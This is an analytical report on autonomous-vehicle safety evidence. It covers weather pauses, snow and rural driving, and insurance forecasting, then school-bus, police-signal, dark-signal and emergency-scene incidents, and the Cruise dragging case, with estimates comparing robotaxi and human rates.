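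Parking the fleet before a storm avoids both mistakes. Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that it had also paused there on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning.

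### The winter record

Waymo has tested its cars in snow for years, mainly in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, Upstate New York and California's Sierra Nevada. It says they have driven tens of thousands of miles in snow. But in July 2025 its director of product management told officials in Boston that the company had "not yet validated the Waymo Driver for fully driverless operations" in snow, The Denver Gazette reports.

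The following winter gave Waymo a chance to practise in Denver, but it was the city's hottest and driest in nearly a century, according to Metzger. Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026) reported that Waymo said data from snowier cities would prepare the whole fleet. That is a reasonable answer for skills such as recognising slush, but it is less convincing for local features, such as which streets the city ploughs first and where meltwater freezes again overnight.

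Denver is the first city with a lot of snow where Waymo runs a commercial driverless service. It gets about 56 inches a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, the coldest city Waymo served before. Waymo had said it was preparing to carry passengers during Denver's winter, according to The Colorado Sun, but when the service opened, the company didn't say whether the cars would drive in snow. There seems to be no public account of whether or how the cars drove in this season's first snow.

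There is no published crash rate for driverless cars in snow either, and the test miles are too few to supply one. If human drivers have about 7.5 injury crashes per million miles in snow, twice the average in Waymo's benchmark, they would have 0.4 over 50,000 snowy miles, so a test fleet with none over that distance would show very little. By the standard used earlier for freeways, a fleet with no injury crashes would need about 490,000 snowy miles to show that it was safer than human drivers. Fifty cars each driving 150 miles a day would take 65 snowy days to cover that distance, which probably means two Denver winters or more.

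### What a parked fleet does to the statistics

If a fleet stays parked in storms, its crash rate covers only the easier days. Its customers may still need to travel, and some of them will go with a human driver. The fleet's crash rate doesn't include the risk they face on those trips.

Suppose a city's robotaxi customers travel 100 million miles a year, 5 million of them in storms. Human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles in normal weather and 6 in storms. The robotaxis have 0.6 in normal weather, and nobody knows their rate in storms.

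| | Crashes in normal weather | Crashes in storms | Total for customers | Fleet's crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans do all the driving | 285 | 30 | 315 | – |
| Robotaxis park in storms, customers go with human drivers | 57 | 30 | 87 | 0.60 |
| Robotaxis park in storms, customers stay at home | 57 | 0 | 57 | 0.60 |
| Robotaxis drive in storms, at 2 per million miles | 57 | 10 | 67 | 0.67 |
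| Robotaxis drive in storms, at 9 per million miles | 57 | 45 | 102 | 1.02 |

As the second and fourth rows show, if robotaxis are safer than people in storms, driving through storms prevents 20 crashes but raises the fleet's published crash rate from 0.60 to 0.67. A company judged by its crash rate would therefore have a reason to park its robotaxis even when driving would be safer for its customers. If robotaxis are worse than people in storms, as in the last row, parking is the right choice.

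The second and third rows have the same published rate, although customers have 30 more crashes in one than in the other. Which row is more realistic depends on whether customers stay at home when service is paused. Many probably did on 23 November, because San Francisco's officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. On an ordinary wet weekday, more of them would switch to human drivers.

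In this example, including storms in the human benchmark when the fleet doesn't drive in them would have a much smaller effect, lowering the rate ratio only from 0.20 to 0.19.

Judging by Waymo's mileage totals, its cars drove about 160,000 miles a day in the Bay Area in the first half of 2026. If average human drivers covered those miles instead, there would be about one more injury crash per day, based on Waymo's benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and its own rate of 0.67. Pausing the service during a flood should add fewer crashes than that, since fewer people travel and the cars may lose some of their safety advantage. But if only a few streets are under water, a pause of a week or more across a whole metropolitan area could plausibly lead to more injuries than it prevents.

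### From one city to the next

An insurer has to price coverage for a fleet entering a new city before the fleet has a crash record there. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Doyeon Jang tries to predict a new city's crash rate from the rates in existing ones. The data are 648 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA from four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. They include very minor contacts, so the rates are far higher than those for injury crashes.

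Waymo doesn't publish monthly mileage for each city, so Jang estimated the total for those months and split it according to each city's share of all Waymo's miles up to the end of 2025. This gives too few miles to Los Angeles and Austin, where Waymo has been expanding faster. The fourth column of the table shows the same total split in proportion to the miles Waymo added in each city in the first half of 2026.

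| City | Reported crashes | Per million miles, Jang's mileage | Per million miles, newer mileage shares | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 5.7 | 0.52 |

The highest crash rate among the cities is 3.5 times the lowest with Jang's mileage and about 1.5 times the lowest with the newer shares. The true ratio is probably between the two. Austin has the highest rate of reported crashes by Jang's estimate but the lowest rate of injury crashes by Waymo's, so an insurer and a passenger might rank the cities differently.

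Jang's model gives more weight to cities that resemble the new city in features such as road layout, population and human crash record. Denver is most like Austin and Phoenix, while Boston is most like San Francisco. The model forecasts 0.98 reported crashes per million miles in Denver (95% range 0.20 to 3.9), 1.18 in Boston (0.14 to 8.3) and 0.68 in Miami (0.05 to 11.3).

These central forecasts are well below the rate in any of the four existing cities, apparently because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. The model's estimate of that effect is e^1.81, a factor of about 6, for the version involved in about 99% of the crashes. Including it would raise Denver's forecast to about 6 crashes per million miles, close to the four-city average of 5.6.

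Weighting cities by similarity has not yet been shown to improve predictions. When Jang hid each of four cities' results in turn and tried to predict them from the other three, the weighted model did no better than one that ignored similarity. In simulations, detecting a benefit reliably took about twelve cities. Waymo was in 14 by September, but its published crash record covers only five areas. The model also has no variable for snow, so its forecast for Denver doesn't apply to winter there.

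Waymo's injury record is more encouraging. It has had fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in all five areas with published figures, including 87% fewer in Atlanta, where it has driven the fewest miles. Denver has only isolated reports so far. In August, another driver rear-ended a Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited that driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Rear-end collisions are also Waymo's most common kind of injury crash elsewhere.

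An automated fleet can have a good average safety record in a new city and still be unable to handle a particular local danger. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 170 million miles by the end of 2025, but four months later its software drove a car into a flood in San Antonio.

### Rural and unpaved roads

Waymo's operating domain in California includes rural roads, but the company doesn't publish separate miles or crashes for them. Other US companies don't seem to either, though some announce total mileage, as Aurora does for its trucks. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a driverless crash rate for rural roads, paved or unpaved. Kodiak's driverless trucks run on private roads in the Texas oilfields, but traffic there is very different from traffic on public country roads.

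In 2024, 63% of rural traffic deaths involved a vehicle leaving its lane or the road. Automated driving could plausibly prevent many of these deaths, because software doesn't get drowsy and can keep a car in its lane. In cities, Waymo's cars have 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than human drivers.

Many country roads have no lane markings or street lights to help an automated car, and a weak mobile signal could cut the car off from remote assistance. Gravel offers less grip than asphalt, and its surface shifts with traffic and rain, so a detailed map would go out of date sooner. Traffic also moves faster than on most city streets, which leaves less time to react to a deer or a slow tractor.

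Robotaxis may stay out of rural areas for financial reasons, even if the technology is ready. A mile of country road probably costs about as much to map as a mile of city street, but far fewer paying passengers travel on it. Limited rural service would also delay evidence about its safety. The human death rate on rural roads is 1.56 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 240 million rural miles without a death to show that it was less deadly. That is nearly as far as Waymo had driven on all roads by June 2026.

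## Investigations and recalls: school buses, police directions and emergency scenes

Some of the best-documented failures of driverless cars happened in fair weather on ordinary city streets, where the cars' crash record is good. Cars drove past school buses that were picking up children, moved off after a police officer told them to stop, and got in the way of fire crews. Most of these incidents hurt nobody, so they hardly show up in crash statistics, as Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) also points out. The evidence comes from recall filings, federal investigations, and complaints by cities and school districts.

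### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Traffic in both directions generally has to wait until the signals are off, although Education Week (2026) notes that state laws differ for four-lane roads and roads with a median.

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. With this software, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive past the extended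 stop arm to clear the road.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of another vehicle's way. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions related to the fault.

That explanation may be incomplete. Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed, so not all of the cars could have stopped and then set off too early. An Austin school official also said some cars didn't stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

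Violations continued after the update. In a letter that NHTSA published, Austin's school district said it had recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo told the district on 5 November that a fix was in place. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update, but the district's count had reached 25 by 10 February.

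In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

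### A wrong answer from remote assistance

In at least one of the later violations, the car first stopped correctly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the clear morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

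In this case, the car stopped correctly, then committed a violation because of the remote agent's answer. A safer design would keep the car stopped for as long as its own sensors detect a stop arm, regardless of what the agent answers. Koopman goes further and suggests treating every stopped school bus as loading. This would cause some unnecessary waits, but they would be short and do little harm.

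Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running, and Waymo refused. A full pause would have sent some passengers back to human drivers, who hit pedestrians far more often. But Koopman also proposed avoiding known bus stops at their scheduled times, which would have removed most of the risk with little disruption to service.

### Whether people pass school buses less often

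Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. In the latest one-day count by state school-transport directors, 101,334 bus drivers reported 56,024 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'*. Scaled up to all bus drivers and a 180-day school year, that is about 38.4 million illegal passes a year.

Austin's school buses carry cameras, which allow a closer comparison. The School Transportation News column *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* reports that about 8,000 drivers and 25 Waymo cars illegally passed the district's buses from mid-August 2025 to 10 February 2026. It concludes that Waymo had 65 times as many violations per vehicle as other motorists.

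Counting vehicles is misleading, because a robotaxi works all day and most private cars are parked most of the time. The column also divides the human violations among all 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin, many of which seldom go near this district's buses. Nobody has published the matching mileage, but it is possible to estimate a range:

| | Illegal passes | Estimated miles | Passes per million miles |
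|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, US survey | 38.4 million | 3.29 trillion | 12 |
| Human drivers, Austin cameras | 8,000 | 3.3–11 billion | 0.7–2.4 |
| Waymo, Austin cameras | 25 | 6–12 million | 2–4 |

The lower estimate of human mileage assumes that the roughly 700,000 residents Koopman gives for the relevant area each drive an average amount, and the higher estimate assumes the same for all 2.1 million vehicles. The Waymo range uses the 10.7 million driverless miles Waymo had driven in Austin by the end of 2025 and the 21.1 million it had reached by June.

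By this estimate, Waymo's rate that autumn and winter was anywhere from slightly below the rate for Austin's drivers to about six times as high. Human drivers were probably better, but by nothing like a factor of 65. (The human miles include freeways and Waymo's include many late-night trips, so both rates would be higher if they covered only streets and hours with school buses.)

Waymo has said that it performs better around school buses than human drivers do. That looks true when its record is compared with the national survey, but doubtful when compared with the Austin camera data. The Austin comparison is fairer because it uses the same cameras on the same buses for both groups, whereas the survey relies on what bus drivers notice and report.

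Koopman also argues that people learn from their fines, since about 98% of the drivers ticketed in Austin's autumn term didn't get a second ticket. That isn't good evidence of learning, because Koopman estimates that only about 1% of drivers pass a bus illegally, so the 2% repeat rate is higher than the rate for everyone else.

If Waymo has really had no citations since March, its cars have improved a lot. At the earlier rate, cameras in Austin would have caught them roughly 7 to 14 times in April and May alone. But citations depend on cameras and police, so having none would mean much less in a city without bus cameras.

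### Police hand signals

One of the two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. A car might stop for an officer's signal but not stay stopped, according to Jiemian News (2026), a Chinese outlet that reported NHTSA's notice. The fault affected software from before a 17 September update.

The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November. There seem to be no reports of the fault since, but a month is too short to tell whether the update worked.

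A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing truck normally assumes the officer's last instruction still applies. Software has to store that instruction and keep following it when the sensors no longer detect the officer. Otherwise, it treats the scene as an ordinary intersection, perhaps with a green light. Waymo hasn't explained the fault in this much detail, but the sequence of events suggests a failure of this kind.

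Gestures are also ambiguous. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, describes driving as a social behaviour, in which people wave each other through and judge from faces what others will do. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do when the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or when an officer sends it towards a freeway that it isn't allowed to use. Programming the car to obey every gesture or to ignore them all can't settle either question.

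### Rules that suspend other rules

School buses, police directions and road closures require an automated car to recognise an unusual situation and apply the right rule ahead of the ordinary one. An officer's hand signal overrides a green light, a school bus's stop arm overrides a driver's usual right to pass a parked bus, and cones override painted lanes, as in the freeway closures that Waymo's cars entered.

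Better sensors help only with recognition. The school-bus fault, like part of the first freeway recall, came from software that ranked its priorities wrongly. Adding a new rule can therefore make the car fail in a situation it used to handle well.

These situations are rare for one driver but not for a large fleet. Suppose a car meets an officer directing traffic once in 20,000 miles. A typical American might meet one every year or two, while Waymo's fleet, which drove about 550,000 miles a day in the first half of 2026, would meet about 27 a day. Waymo should therefore be able to collect plenty of examples, but they are difficult because they vary so much. An officer may stand in the road or beside it, use a torch or a whistle, or point at one car.

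### Dark traffic lights

In December 2025 a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars blocked intersections. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark light as an all-way stop. Waymo said its cars do this too, and passed through more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer.

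Such a queue can form quickly. If each of Waymo's roughly 70 agents on duty can answer two questions a minute, together they can answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each send a question in the two minutes after the lights fail, the agents answer 280 in that time, which leaves 520 waiting. The last car then waits almost four more minutes at its intersection.

Remote assistance works well when cars run into trouble at different times, but a power cut, flood or earthquake affects many cars at once. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed with less checking. That should shorten the queue for remote assistance, though the change won't be fully tested until another large outage.

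### Blocked fire crews and ambulances

San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 after driverless cars interfered with emergency crews dozens of times (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). A fire scene combines most of the difficulties above, with engines parked across lanes, hoses on the ground and firefighters waving at traffic. A car that can't work out a way through may stop and block an ambulance.

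A firefighter can shout at a human driver to move, and California's new rules try to give emergency officials a similar way to move driverless cars. Companies had until 1 July 2026 to fit their cars with a two-way voice link, and they must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send a company an electronic message to clear its cars from an area or keep them out, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. Police can now cite the company for a car's traffic violations.

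The area order should be very useful at a large fire, because it keeps other robotaxis from arriving. It may do less about a car that is already stuck in front of an engine. Waymo's ordinary remote agents can't steer, so someone with the authority to move the car still has to move it, and even two minutes is a long delay for a patient in cardiac arrest. There are no published counts from before and after July to show whether the rules have reduced the number of blocked crews.

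### The Cruise dragging case

A car can also do serious harm after a crash if its software fails to identify what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and drove away. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped.

The car stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and failed to detect that the woman was underneath. The car then began a minimal risk manoeuvre, pulling over towards the kerb to clear the lane, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

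After most minor collisions, a car should pull over, because it can cause another crash if it stays in a traffic lane. But it should not move if someone may be underneath. A human driver who had just hit a person would normally stay put and get out to look, but a driverless car has no driver to check.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash of this kind. Cruise never tested the change in driverless service, because General Motors closed the robotaxi business before that service resumed.

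Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the agency later fined the company $1.5 million. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Investigators usually depend on the company for sensor data, so a case report may leave out what the company does not disclose.

An attentive and honest driver would very probably have avoided dragging the woman, but the human driver who first hit her fled. Roughly a quarter of US pedestrian deaths in recent years were in hit-and-run crashes. Whether the average driver behaves better than driverless cars after hitting someone is less certain, and nobody has measured it.

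The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had an immature system and a test driver who was there to catch its failures. The NTSB found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and discarded her earlier path each time. The test driver was looking at a phone. Cruise's car, by contrast, was in driverless operation, with nobody on board to notice its mistake.

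### A child hit near a school

In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. Waymo reported minor injuries and said the child had run out from behind a tall parked vehicle. It said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

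The human figure comes from Waymo's own model. Even if it is right, it doesn't account for a human driving at a different speed, because it assumes that the human would also have been going 17 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for an area with young children, including whether it kept to posted speed limits, and how it responded after the impact. The NTSB has opened its own investigation.

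A small change in approach speed makes a large difference here. With the dry-road grip and half-second reaction time assumed earlier, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph travels about 25 feet between the child's appearance and the impact. At 16 mph, the same car would have needed 24 feet to stop and might just have missed the child. The calculation is rough, but it shows why a fast reaction doesn't prove that the car was driving carefully enough. Nothing public shows whether Waymo has since changed how its cars drive near schools.

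A petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones, and includes video of several incidents. It covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). In October 2026, NHTSA was evaluating the petition and had not decided whether to open a full investigation, so it had made no official finding on the cause and had not required a fix.

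A petition is weak evidence of how common a problem is, since the petitioner chooses which videos to send. But if the claim is true, the speeding is hard to excuse, because a school-zone limit is usually posted on a sign, often with its hours or a flashing light, and a car doesn't have to interpret anyone's gestures to follow it. People often speed near schools too, so a fair test would compare robotaxis with other cars on the same streets at the same hours.

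### One fault in a whole fleet

Because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, one bad release can outweigh months of good driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers wrongly pass 2% of the stopped school buses they meet. A fleet passes only 0.5% for ten months of the year, but a bad release raises that to 20% for the other two:

(10 × 0.5% + 2 × 20%) ÷ 12 = 3.75%

Although the fleet is better than human drivers for most of the year, it is almost twice as bad as them over the full year. The average also depends on how quickly the company finds the fault, which is why regulators care about how quickly and how well companies repair faults.

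Shared faults also make it harder to use past mileage as evidence. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation, it reasoned that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles. If Waymo's account of the cause is right, nearly all of those miles came before the faulty release, so they would be little evidence about this fault. Koopman likewise argues, against Waymo, that miles driven on old software can't prove the current version safe. That argument is weak for injury crashes, where Waymo's rate has been stable, but convincing for a situation as specific as a stopped school bus.

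### Why case reports can't give a rate

Six vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street that morning. Five had human drivers, and the sixth, a robotaxi, became the subject of a federal investigation. Investigating it makes sense because a fault could affect thousands of other cars. But robotaxis also attract attention because they are new, and someone who reads only investigations of them will get an exaggerated idea of how often they drive badly compared with people.

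Other incidents never reach an investigator. Austin's school buses have cameras, but those in many districts don't, so a city with no recorded violations may have no way of recording them.

There are useful counts of human drivers illegally passing school buses, but there seem to be no figures for how often they mishandle hand signals or dark traffic lights, or block emergency crews. Human drivers are probably better at following an officer's directions or making way for a fire engine, since they can understand speech and ask what to do. But this is an assumption, and drivers do ignore police, block junctions and fail to hear sirens.

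Even the school-bus count leaves out how often drivers stopped as they should. School Transportation News reports that Michael Hout, a New Mexico State University researcher who studies visual attention, has called for counts that include legal stops, routes and times of day. Waymo could probably use its driving logs to publish how many stopped school buses its cars met and how many they passed. Bus cameras could provide the same figures for human drivers if someone also counted the drivers who waited.
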